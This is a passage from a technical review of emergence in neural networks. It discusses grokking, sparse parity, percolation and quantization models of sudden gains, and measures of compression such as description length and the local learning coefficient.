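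A rough model shows why this growth can stay hidden on new pairs. Suppose the amount the circuit adds to the right answer's score rises steadily from 0 to 10, while the memorised solution adds 6 to a wrong answer's score. The output stays wrong until the circuit adds more than 6 or the memorised solution's contribution shrinks enough. But all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the jump, because the test loss also fell suddenly.

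The circuit formed gradually, but the network changed more suddenly during cleanup, when the memorised solution disappeared. The total size of the weights dropped sharply, and the weights concentrated just as sharply on a few frequencies.

### A task with no partial credit

The idea of a progress measure comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied *sparse parity*. This task resembles the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues but has a single output. In one version, the input has 50 bits, and the output should be 1 if an odd number of three particular bits are 1.

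Suppose the three are bits 4, 19 and 33. If bit 4 is 1, the answer depends on whether bits 19 and 33 match, which they do half the time, so bit 4 alone has zero mutual information with the answer. Bits 4 and 19 together don't help either, since bit 33 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the three together determine the answer, which makes this an extreme case of synergy. Someone testing the accuracy of different sets of three bits would get no hint when two of the bits were right, and there are 19,600 sets to try.

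Most of the networks that Barak and colleagues trained stayed near chance for a long time and then learned the task quickly. Two results suggest that this sudden gain was not a random search finally succeeding. Random searches sometimes succeed at the start, but none of the million runs in one experiment did. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar amounts of time to learn the task, even when they were trained on different random examples.

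The networks can do better than random search because a neuron doesn't respond to every input. Take five bits, written as +1 or −1, where the answer is bit 1 times bit 2. A neuron adds up the five bits and is active only if the total is positive. Over all 32 inputs, each bit matches the answer half the time. But among the 16 inputs that activate the neuron, bits 1 and 2 each match the answer 11 times, and the other three bits each match it 7 times. Training adjusts the neuron's weights using only the inputs that activate it, so it pushes the weights for bits 1 and 2 up and the others slightly down. This difference becomes very small with more bits, but it is there from the first step. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with suitable starting weights can learn parities this way if it sees enough examples at each step.

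### Why the score stays flat

They also proved that a long plateau occurs in an idealised network. It splits the inputs into groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. With three groups, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three have the same value w, then

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t) if w starts at 1,

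where t is the time as a share of the point at which w would become infinite. The irrelevant weights don't change. For groups of 10,000 bits, the accuracy works out roughly as follows:

| Share of the time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 34 | 51% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.7% | 300 | 99.6% |

The random contributions of the other 9,999 weights typically add up to about 100, so the relevant weight can grow tenfold without visibly affecting the accuracy. The theorem covers any case with three or more relevant bits. As the groups get larger, the share of the time that the network's error is at least 49% approaches 100%.

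In ordinary networks, the team tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It rose during the plateau in a way that distinguished real learning from training on random answers. This measure is less specific than those for modular addition, because it shows steady movement towards a solution but not how much of the mechanism already works.

Some wide networks learned sparse parity with no plateau, their error falling steadily from the start. These networks used a polynomial as their activation function, where most networks use a simple threshold. So neither the task nor the ability a network ends up with determines whether the gain is sudden.

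### An ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal

The order of events was different in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, by Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024). They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which never appeared in training.

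With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. The team then took saved checkpoints and either added a "blue" component to the model's activations or exaggerated the blue in the prompt. Both methods reliably produced the circles in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but not earlier. Giving an intermediate checkpoint the final version of the part that processes the prompt also worked from about the same point. The model could apparently draw the circles at 6,000 steps but had not yet learned to do so in response to an ordinary prompt.

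Park and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities. Their model saw no women with hats in training, and ordinary prompts failed to produce them throughout two million training steps. Intervening on the model's activations, however, began to produce them at around 500,000 steps.

The intervention failed at earlier checkpoints, which shows that something in the model had to change first. This is a good answer to the worry that the intervention supplies part of the ability. The paper also claims that the internal change is sudden, unlike the gradual change in grokking, but the evidence for this is weaker. This claim is based on how often a classifier recognised the images as small and blue. A mechanism could have been growing for some time before that score changed, as in modular addition.

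### Which change counts as emergence?

Barez and colleagues point out that changes in behaviour and changes in mechanism don't have to happen together or be equally abrupt. An internal criterion for emergence therefore has to specify which of the two it refers to.

In modular addition, the time of emergence can shift by thousands of epochs depending on what the definition requires of the mechanism. If a compact mechanism only has to exist, the ability emerged by about epoch 9,400, while the network was still failing on pairs it hadn't trained on. If the mechanism also has to account for success on new pairs, which is closer to the 2025 definition, the ability emerged during the cleanup phase of training. If the mechanism has to form suddenly, the ability never emerged, even though the network learned a compact algorithm that generalises almost perfectly.

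Requiring the internal structure to form suddenly would therefore exclude one of the clearest examples of what the internal criterion is meant to capture. Krakauer and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring a jump, but they don't specify how much of the network's success the compact variables must explain. The restricted and excluded losses could provide a threshold. The image generators also raise the question of whether success under intervention should count as having the ability. If the definition requires good performance, the answer depends on which prompts and interventions the test allows.

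### Do progress measures explain grokking?

*Beyond Progress Measures*, by Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), objects that progress measures describe what changes during grokking but don't explain why it happens. A measure may track some property of networks with small weights, but nobody has proved that weight decay must produce that property or that the property must improve accuracy on new pairs.

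Their own theory has two parts. Once the network fits its training data, weight decay makes its representations of the numbers more evenly spaced. The network can then answer a new pair correctly if there are training pairs nearby with the same answer. They propose a simpler progress measure based on this theory, the average distance between the representations of consecutive numbers:

MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

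where p is the number at which addition starts again and φ(i) is the network's representation of i. In one-layer transformers, this measure and the test loss followed similar curves.

The theory also implies that gaps in the training data should limit how far accuracy can rise. With p = 97 and randomly chosen training pairs, accuracy reached 100%. When the team withheld every pair in which both numbers were 60 or less, accuracy reached only 57%. Some of the drop may come from having fewer examples, because the team trained on 30% of the pairs that remained, or about 1,700 pairs instead of about 2,800.

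The proofs are less complete than the paper claims. A key step considers the constraint from only a single answer, and the solution it constructs gives every number the same representation, which would make addition impossible. The MED would also fall if weight decay shrank all the representations by the same proportion. In transformers with more layers, the MED kept falling while test accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, so it doesn't capture everything that generalisation needs. The idea of nearby numbers also fits Nanda and colleagues' network poorly, because at one of its frequencies consecutive numbers are 166° apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle.

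The objection is partly right. The restricted and excluded losses explain how the network answers new pairs and why its test score lags behind the circuit's growth, but not why training finds this algorithm or why it takes so long. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come, and they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track. The objection is weaker against the work on parity, where the account of hidden progress derives both the growth of the relevant weights and the plateau from the training rule.

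*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes a causal theory of grokking that makes new predictions. In this theory, weight decay favours the general circuit because that circuit can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Memorising takes smaller weights when there are fewer examples to store, so a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough dataset. This happened in experiments on many tasks, and test accuracy often fell to nearly zero.

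But weight decay can't be the whole explanation. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes earlier work that produced grokking without it, and concludes that there is still no unified theory. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) expresses the weights in terms of sines and cosines and follows them to analyse how training selects the frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the sines and cosines from statistics of the training data, rather than assume in advance that they are relevant. It points out that training won't necessarily find an algorithm just because the algorithm can solve the task.

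Researchers can tell whether a trained network adds by a compact method without knowing why training produced that method. But Barez and colleagues caution that grokking experiments use small datasets, many passes over the same examples and different amounts of weight decay, and that nobody has shown the experiments' quantitative results apply to large-scale training.

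## What do simple models say about when a jump will come?

Nanda and colleagues could follow a circuit's growth in detail but couldn't predict when the test score would jump. Other researchers have tried to derive the timing from the data or the task. Their models leave out most of a network's workings and use only a few quantities, such as how many pairs of words could occur together, how many steps a task takes, or how often a skill is useful.

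### When separate facts link up

Suppose a text mentions men who walk, men who are stoic, and lawyers who walk, but never a stoic lawyer. A reader could guess that lawyers can be stoic, because lawyers walk, as men do, and men are sometimes stoic. The text might also mention telephones that ring, but nothing in it links lawyers to ringing. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, propose that a network starts to generalise to unseen pairs of things and properties when enough of the pairs it has seen are linked by a shared thing or property.

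One simple model represents the data as a graph, with objects on one side, properties on the other, and a line for every pair that has appeared in training. Objects and properties belong to the same cluster if a chain of lines connects them. *Percolation theory* studies how such clusters grow as lines are added at random. With few lines there are only small clusters, but beyond a threshold one cluster takes up a substantial share of the graph.

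With 100 objects and 400 properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs. The threshold is near the square root of that number, or 200 observed pairs. At that point, the average object has 2 lines and the average property has 0.5. Someone who follows a line from an object to a property will find about 0.5 further lines there on average, and about 2 further lines at each object those lead to. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of lines by 0.5 × 2 = 1. Below 1, chains die out. Above 1, they can keep branching until they reach much of the graph. For m observed pairs, the factor is

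(m/100) × (m/400) = m²/40,000.

These are the results for a very large graph with the same average number of lines per object and property:

| Observed pairs | Branching factor | Objects in the large cluster | Properties in the large cluster | Possible pairs inside the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 2.25 | 71% | 41% | 29% |
| 400 | 4 | 91% | 60% | 54% |
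| 800 | 16 | nearly 100% | 86% | 86% |

At 300 pairs, the network has seen less than 1% of the possible combinations, but the cluster already covers 29% of them. The cluster grows continuously from zero, so the theory predicts that a flat curve will bend upwards rather than jump.

### An artificial language

To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial language with its own grammar, 900 objects and 18,000 descriptive properties. They divided the objects and properties equally into ten classes. Any property in a class is valid for any object in the same class, but the training sentences paired each object with only 15% of its valid properties. The network learned to write sentences, put scrambled sentences in order, and write sentences that contain given words. Each training step used new sentences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise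 first, unlike in grokking.

The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to nearly always matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects, and soon afterwards it suddenly improved at the other two tasks. The descriptive properties it chose were still valid only slightly more than 10% of the time, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. This figure began to climb after roughly 10,000 steps and eventually reached 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorised pairs could account for 20% at best, so the network must have inferred some pairs it had not seen.

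An object's class would be a good macro variable. The class is enough to decide which properties are valid for the object, and ten classes replace a table of 16 million pairs. But the evidence that the network learned the classes comes from its outputs, and the team did not locate a class variable in its activations.

Their definition of emergence is therefore only partly internal. The model must improve nonlinearly on a task, improve on several tasks at the same time, and learn a structure in the data that the ability depends on. Krakauer and colleagues don't require a sudden improvement, and they look for the structure inside the network.

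### How well did the predicted timing fit?

The team varied the number of descriptive properties from 14,800 to 38,800 while keeping the number of objects at 900. If the threshold grows with the square root of the number of properties, the bend should come about 1.6 times later in the largest language than in the smallest. When they divided the number of training steps by this square root, the bends for descriptive properties roughly lined up. The timing of the earlier gains in grammar and verbs did not change, which also fits the theory.

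The match is loose, however. Lubana and colleagues mostly judged the alignment by eye, and for one measure they thought any power between 0.5 and 1 might fit, although 0.5 aligned the bends better. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the delay grew with the power 1.5, so it was about 4.2 times as long in the largest language. With twice as many objects, the power rose to about 2. They can't explain these results but suspect that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms.

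The absolute timing is also a problem. The threshold for the main language is √(900 × 18,000), or about 4,000 pairs. Each training step used 128 sentences, of which roughly a quarter described an object, so the network would have received 4,000 pairs within about 130 steps, but the bend came much later. In a separate calculation, the team assumes that the network needs to see a pair at least four times to learn it. If four times is enough and all the training pairs are equally common, the network would have learned 4,000 pairs after about 7,000 steps, which is close to the observed time. But the delay would then grow roughly as the number of properties to the power 0.85, not the predicted 0.5. Simple counting therefore has difficulty accounting for both the observed time and the predicted growth rate.

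### When several abilities all have to work

If a task has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, that rises to 35%. The arithmetic is the same as in all-or-nothing scoring, with steps or skills in place of tokens.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used this effect to explain sudden gains in diffusion models. They trained the models on images of large red circles and three other kinds of shape, each of which differed from a large red circle in one feature. The hardest test was to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training shape in at least two features. The models learned to draw the training shapes first, then shapes that differed from a training shape in one feature at around the 20th pass through the data, and small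 blue triangles at around the 40th.

The team trained classifiers to recognise shape, colour and size, and multiplied their three probabilities to score each image. This product rose suddenly, while a score that added the three results rose more smoothly. However, colour stayed poor until late in training. Once shape and size are almost always right, the product nearly equals the colour score, so much of the jump may come from the model learning colour late, and multiplication doesn't explain why it did.

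The team also offers a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n abilities, and the model has a chance p of learning each one at every step and never forgets it. The chance that it has learned them all by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, the formula gives these times:

| Abilities needed | Step at which P reaches 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 453 |
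| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of abilities delays the halfway point by a little over 200 steps, so the delay grows only logarithmically. The rise from 10% to 90% also takes longer in this example, at about 300 steps for a hundred abilities compared with about 220 for one. Okawa and colleagues describe learning as much sharper when a task combines more abilities, but here the rise only looks sharper because the flat stretch before it is so much longer.

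Under the multiplicative account, a jump can happen when existing circuits become more reliable, without any new structure forming at that time. The jump would therefore not count as emergence under the internal criterion, although the earlier formation of one of the circuits might.

The formula also assumes that a model can combine its abilities as soon as it has them, which isn't always true. In another experiment, two features of the training images always changed together. In one training set, for example, the circles and triangles were all either large and red or small and blue. The models could not reliably separate those features, and further training on a missing combination did not solve the problem.

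### Many skills and one smooth curve

The percolation and composition models concern particular tasks, whereas *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain how abrupt gains are compatible with a smooth fall in the overall loss. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units called *quanta*. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the model in three assumptions: networks learn discrete computations that reduce the loss, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often a computation is used falls as a power law with its rank in usefulness.

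Suppose the skill in place k on the list is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and the loss is the total frequency of the skills the network hasn't learned. The loss is then approximately proportional to 1/n after the network has learned n skills:

| Skills learned | Share of the original loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

When the network learns the 500th skill, it goes from failing to succeeding on examples that need that skill. But this removes only about 0.2% of the remaining loss, far too little to see on a normal graph. More generally, if the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/kᵃ with a above 1, the loss after learning n skills falls as 1/nᵃ⁻¹. The loss curve is therefore smooth because of how skills are distributed in the data, even though the network learns each one abruptly.

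In this model, an ability appears when the network has enough room and training to learn every skill that is used more often. To predict when an ability will appear, a researcher would have to know how often it is useful, which can differ from how often its topic comes up. For example, a text can contain many sums whose answers a language model could copy from an earlier line without adding.

In multitask sparse parity, a network has to learn many parity tasks at once. Each task has its own relevant bits, and some tasks come up far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a solvable model of this problem that Nam and colleagues developed in 2024. In it, the network learns each skill along an S-shaped curve, quickly but not instantly, and the skill's threshold depends on the amount of data, model size and training time.

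A simple equation shows why frequency affects the timing. If a skill has strength s between 0 and 1 and frequency p, and it grows faster once it has begun to work, then

ds/dt = p s(1 − s).

For a skill that starts at 0.001 and appears in 1% of examples, s reaches 10% at time 471, 50% at 691 and 90% at 910. A skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach each level. On a graph with a logarithmic time axis, the two curves have the same shape, but the second is further to the right.

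*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how the loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. Its alternative, the Domino model, accounts for the way many training methods adjust the size of each update, which can speed up the learning of rare skills. In this model, the nth skill arrives at a time proportional to n. In the example with frequencies of 1/k², a network that learns by simple exposure would take about 100 times as long to reach skill 100 as to reach skill 10, but only 10 times as long in the Domino model. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling either.

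### From toy data to ordinary text

The models disagree about what someone would need to measure to predict a jump:

| Model | Cause of the jump | What sets the timing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | Known pairs link into a large cluster | Number of objects and properties | Artificial language, with a rough match for descriptive properties |
| Composition | Several abilities have to work together | Number of abilities and how fast each improves | Synthetic images, with partial support from photographs |
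| Quantization | The network learns a discrete skill | How often the skill is useful | Toy data and a tentative match to language models |
| Multitask sparse parity | A skill passes through the steep part of its curve | Frequency, data, model size and training time | Comparison with simulated networks |

Only the quantization paper tested its theory on natural language. Michaud and colleagues sorted a language model's behaviour into skills using its gradients, which give the direction in which an example would change the weights. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow a power law, with an exponent that matches the observed fall in the loss. This supports the theory's assumption about frequencies, but it doesn't show that the model learns each skill abruptly, or when it learns each one.

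Lubana and colleagues leave testing percolation in natural language to future work and suggest starting with Pythia checkpoints. It will be hard to decide what counts as a pair, because the facts in ordinary text can link up in many ways, whereas their own language has a fixed list of objects and properties. Okawa and colleagues did try photographs of celebrities that varied in gender, hair colour and smiling. The models again mostly learned combinations in order of their distance from the training data, but they learned one new combination before the training combinations.

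### Three kinds of jump

Zhao separates three possible explanations of a sudden gain, each of which requires different evidence: an effect of the metric, a finite-size transition, and the formation of a mechanism.

A *metric effect* should disappear or weaken under a continuous score. It can also come from mixing easy and hard questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of both, and accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on the easy questions while rising from 10% to 20% on the hard ones. The average stays at 35% despite the progress on hard questions. It starts to rise once the easy score stops falling, if the hard score keeps improving. The multiplicative account is closest to this category when the separate abilities improve smoothly.

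In a *finite-size transition*, the curve for any real system is smooth but becomes sharper as the system grows. Percolation is a standard example. Near the threshold λ_c, Zhao describes the score of a system of size s approximately as

A(λ) = F((λ − λ_c) s^(1/ν)),

where λ is the quantity that changes, such as the density of observed pairs, F is a fixed curve, and ν determines how quickly the transition narrows. In ordinary random graphs ν is 3, so a graph with a thousand times as many nodes has a transition about ten times narrower. A good test would therefore look at whether the bend sharpens as the language grows. Lubana and colleagues concentrated on when the bend came, and they changed the number of properties by a factor of only 2.6.

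*Mechanism formation* is the only one of the three that would satisfy an internal criterion by itself. Zhao asks for a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an ablation that removes it, a patch that restores it, and a mathematical model that predicts the threshold. The quantization model assumes that discrete mechanisms exist, but sorting examples by their gradients doesn't identify the circuits. Induction heads in small models come closer to meeting Zhao's standard, because researchers have ablated them and worked out how their formation time depends on context length.

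## Can compression inside a network be measured?

Krakauer and colleagues treat a compressed description that still predicts a system's behaviour as the minimum sign of emergence, but they don't say how to measure the compression. Researchers have separate measures for a network's training data, activations and weights. A network that predicts its training data well compresses that data. Its activations are more compact if they vary in fewer independent ways, and its weights are more compact if they can be stored in a smaller file. A network can become more compact in one of these senses and less compact in another.

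### A message in two parts

The *minimum description length principle* combines the data and the weights in one measure. Suppose someone wants to send a dataset to a person who doesn't have it. The sender can first transmit a trained network, and then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data from the network's predictions. The total length of the message is

C(M) + H(D | M),

where C(M) is the length of the description of the network M, and H(D | M) is the length of the data D once the receiver has the network. The principle prefers the network that makes the total shortest. A network that has only memorised the data gains nothing, because it moves the data from the second part of the message to the first.

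The second part is the training loss expressed in bits. A token takes 3 bits to encode if the model gave it a probability of 1/8, and 1 bit if the probability was 1/2. Every improvement in the training loss therefore compresses the data better, and such improvements are too common to single out emergence. The bits saved can also exceed the bits needed to describe a more complicated network. If a change lowers the loss by 0.1 bits per token over 100 billion tokens, it saves 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, so the whole message gets shorter even if the description of the network grows by a gigabyte.

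The first part is harder to measure. Ideally it would be the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the network, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million ones, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. No program can calculate this length for every object, but the length of a compressed file plus the length of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

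### Compressing networks as they grok

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured this upper limit while small transformers learned modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Ordinary file compression was almost useless for this, because the compressed size barely changed during training. A standard program such as bzip2 has to preserve all the random detail left in the weights by their starting values and by training.

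The team therefore used the loss to choose which details to discard. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a *singular value*. Their procedure drops the weakest patterns, rounds the remaining numbers to a grid, and compresses the result with bzip2. A search program tries different cut-offs and grids and keeps the smallest file that still gives a network with a loss within a set tolerance of the original's. This coarse-graining of the weights produced files 30–40 times smaller than plain compression did.

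Measured with these files, the complexity of networks that generalised rose while they memorised the training pairs and fell as they began to answer new pairs correctly. Networks without weight decay or a similar constraint stayed complex and never generalised.

The result depends on a good compressor. When the team rounded the weights but didn't drop weak patterns, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared in some networks trained with weight decay. The main experiments also used a generous tolerance, allowing the loss to change by 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, a simplified copy of a nearly perfect network could give the right answer a typical probability of only about 37%, though that is still far better than the 1 in 113 expected from guessing. The rise and fall did persist at other tolerances.

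DeMoss and colleagues connect complexity to generalisation with a known bound:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. In the addition task, n was about 2,550. The square root is below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100 bits, so the whole network would have to fit into well under a kilobyte. None of the networks came close enough for the bound to guarantee anything. The theory gives a reason to expect simpler networks to generalise, but it doesn't prove that these networks generalised because they were simple.

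### Counting the directions that matter

The *local learning coefficient* measures how freely the weights can change near a solution without raising the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same behaviour.

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, might have its lowest loss when both are zero. Within a small square around that point, the weight settings with a loss below a given tolerance cover some area. The coefficient measures how quickly this area shrinks as the tolerance is lowered.

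| Loss near the solution | Area that remains when the tolerance falls to 1/100 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1/100 | 1 |
| w₁² | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ | about 1/3 | 1/4 |

In the first case both directions matter, and in the second only one does. In the third, the loss rises so slowly at first that the direction counts for even less. The coefficient is therefore roughly half the number of directions that matter. More generally, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks approximately as

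V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the coefficient, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity.

The coefficient λ is also directly related to description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved under certain assumptions that a two-part message describing n examples need only be about λ log n longer than the shortest possible message. If all d weights matter fully, λ is d/2, so with a million examples each weight adds about 10 bits. Directions that don't matter add nothing, because the sender doesn't have to specify them precisely.

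Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it with

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby sampled weights − loss at the solution).

A program gets the samples by starting from the trained weights and moving them repeatedly, partly down the slope of the loss and partly at random, while a weak pull keeps them near the start. The factor β sets how strongly the loss restrains the random movement. The samples stay close to the start in steep directions and move further in gently curved ones, but each direction of either kind adds about 1/2 to the estimate, while flat directions add nothing. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, so an average rise of 2 in the loss would give an estimate of 60.

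These estimates depend on the sampler's settings and may be systematically biased. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, but researchers apply the estimator to checkpoints throughout training.

### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the estimator to divide training into stages. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, smoothed the curve of the coefficient, and put a boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads during each stage.

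| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | To use token positions and complete common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The boundaries came from the coefficient and not from knowledge of induction heads, so the match is informative. Other training runs had similar stages. But the stages are broader than the mechanisms. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues also point out that researchers have matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training.

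If gains came from compression, the coefficient should fall when the model acquires an ability. It did fall during the third stage, when previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest this may come from interactions between heads. The theory behind the stages mostly predicts the opposite. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. Such a learner favours regions where

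n × loss + λ log n

is smallest. Suppose one solution has a loss of 1.00 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.99 and a coefficient of 30. The simpler one wins until there are about 20,000 examples, and then the more accurate one takes over. The typical jump in this theory is therefore towards a better and more complex solution. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain the stages in which the coefficient falls.

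Their second model, with about 50,000 parameters, shows that simplification doesn't guarantee generalisation. It had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the simplest case, if 1 goes with 3 and 2 with 6, then 5 should go with 15. The model first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the coefficient fell sharply, and many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the activations, went to zero. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. It became less general as it became simpler, by Krakauer and colleagues' standard, which requires success in situations unlike the training data.

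### Language models become harder to compress

Urdshals and colleagues compared the coefficient with actual compression in Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and looked for the fewest values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model that needs more values is less compressible.

Checkpoints with larger coefficients generally needed more values. Over long stretches of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is encouraging because the two measures work very differently. But the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise with training, so anything else that rose steadily would also correlate with them. The theory predicts a linear relationship with the number of *bits* per weight. The paper reports this relationship in one place, but elsewhere it reports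 a linear relationship with the number of values, which doubles with every extra bit. Over a narrow range, both relationships could look linear.

Other kinds of compression agreed less well with the coefficient. When the team dropped weak patterns from the weight matrices, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its coefficient kept rising. Removing random attention heads gave results too irregular to compare.

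The overall trend is a problem for any definition that requires a network to become more compact as it gains abilities. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the coefficients rose smoothly during training and the models became harder to compress. The difference from grokking probably comes from the training data. A network that learns modular addition is trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, so it can memorise the answers and later discard them. A language model keeps getting new text, so it has more to learn, and its weights can hold more information even as it compresses the data better.

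### The information bottleneck

Researchers have also claimed that activations become compressed during training. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first learn to fit their training labels, then go through a longer phase in which hidden layers lose information about the input but keep the information needed to predict the label. They linked this phase, which fits *information bottleneck* theory, to good generalisation.

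The information is hard to measure. In a network without random noise, each input determines the activations exactly, and different inputs usually produce at least slightly different activations. The exact mutual information between inputs and activations therefore stays the same unless the researcher rounds the activations into bins or adds noise.

Suppose a neuron outputs tanh(wx), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and x is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4. With bins 0.2 wide, a weight of w = 0.2 puts every input in a separate bin, so the binned output carries 3 bits. If the weight grows to 2, all the positive inputs fall in the top bin and all the negative ones in the bottom bin, which leaves 1 bit. The neuron appears to have compressed its input, but only because its weight grew. A neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and wx for positive ones never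 levels off at the top, so a larger weight doesn't push its positive inputs into the same bin.

In 2018, Saxe and colleagues raised this objection with theory and experiments. They found that the compression phase depended mainly on activation functions that level off at both ends, and that networks could generalise without this phase. They also found that hidden layers do compress parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, but do so while the network is fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards. Their results refute the claim that generalisation needs a late compression phase, but leave open a narrower kind of compression, in which a network discards only what the task doesn't require. This is closer to the screening off that Krakauer and colleagues want.

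### The shape of a spectrum

Researchers can avoid bins by measuring how much the activations vary in each independent direction and sorting these variances from largest to smallest. The sorted list is a *spectrum*. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) describes spectra in which the jth variance is proportional to 1/j^α. A larger α means fewer directions account for most of the variation.

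This method also requires researchers to choose which part of the spectrum to fit, and *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) reports that the slope depends on that choice. In networks trained to sort images into ten classes, the largest variances reflect the class averages, so the paper starts its fits at the 11th direction.

The number of dimensions also doesn't always fall when a network improves. It rose in BERT just before the jump in grammatical ability, and in Shai and colleagues' networks as those networks got better at predicting noisy data.

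Weights also have spectra, and Krakauer and colleagues find one result about them more persuasive than any jump in scores. It concerns *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls as models get larger, rises to a peak around the size at which they can just fit all their training data, and then falls again. They don't consider this curve evidence of emergence, because simple linear and polynomial regression can produce it. But they cite a manuscript in preparation by Guth and Ménard, according to which the weight spectrum of an image-processing network changes from an exponential to a power law at the peak. They take this as a qualitative change in the network's representations and call it an emergent capability.

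A change of this kind could be a genuine reorganisation, but it isn't obviously compression. Suppose a spectrum has 100 directions. This is how many of them it takes to account for 95% of the variation:

| Variance in place j | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| Halves at each place (exponential) | 5 |
| Proportional to 1/j² (power law) | 11 |
| Proportional to 1/j (power law) | 78 |

A power law has a longer tail, so a switch to one can easily mean that more directions matter, though the exact numbers depend on how steep each curve is. The result may therefore fit the condition about novel bases better than the one about compression.

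The 2025 paper describes the finding in only a few sentences and gives no figures. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023), an earlier study by Guth, Ménard and others, found that weight spectra have an exponential part, visible even in a single network, followed by a tail of the shape that random noise produces. The tail became flatter as the researchers used more samples to estimate the spectrum. A convincing test of the 2025 finding would therefore have to show that the switch to a power law at the peak doesn't come from this tail or from the choice of which part of the spectrum to fit.

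Better evidence of a change in weight spectra would still reveal little about grokking. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) derives double descent as a phase transition in the training process, which supports the comparison with physics. But *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that double descent in a linear model follows a different mathematical law near its critical point than grokking does, and treats the two as different kinds of transition.

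### Does compression cause generalisation?

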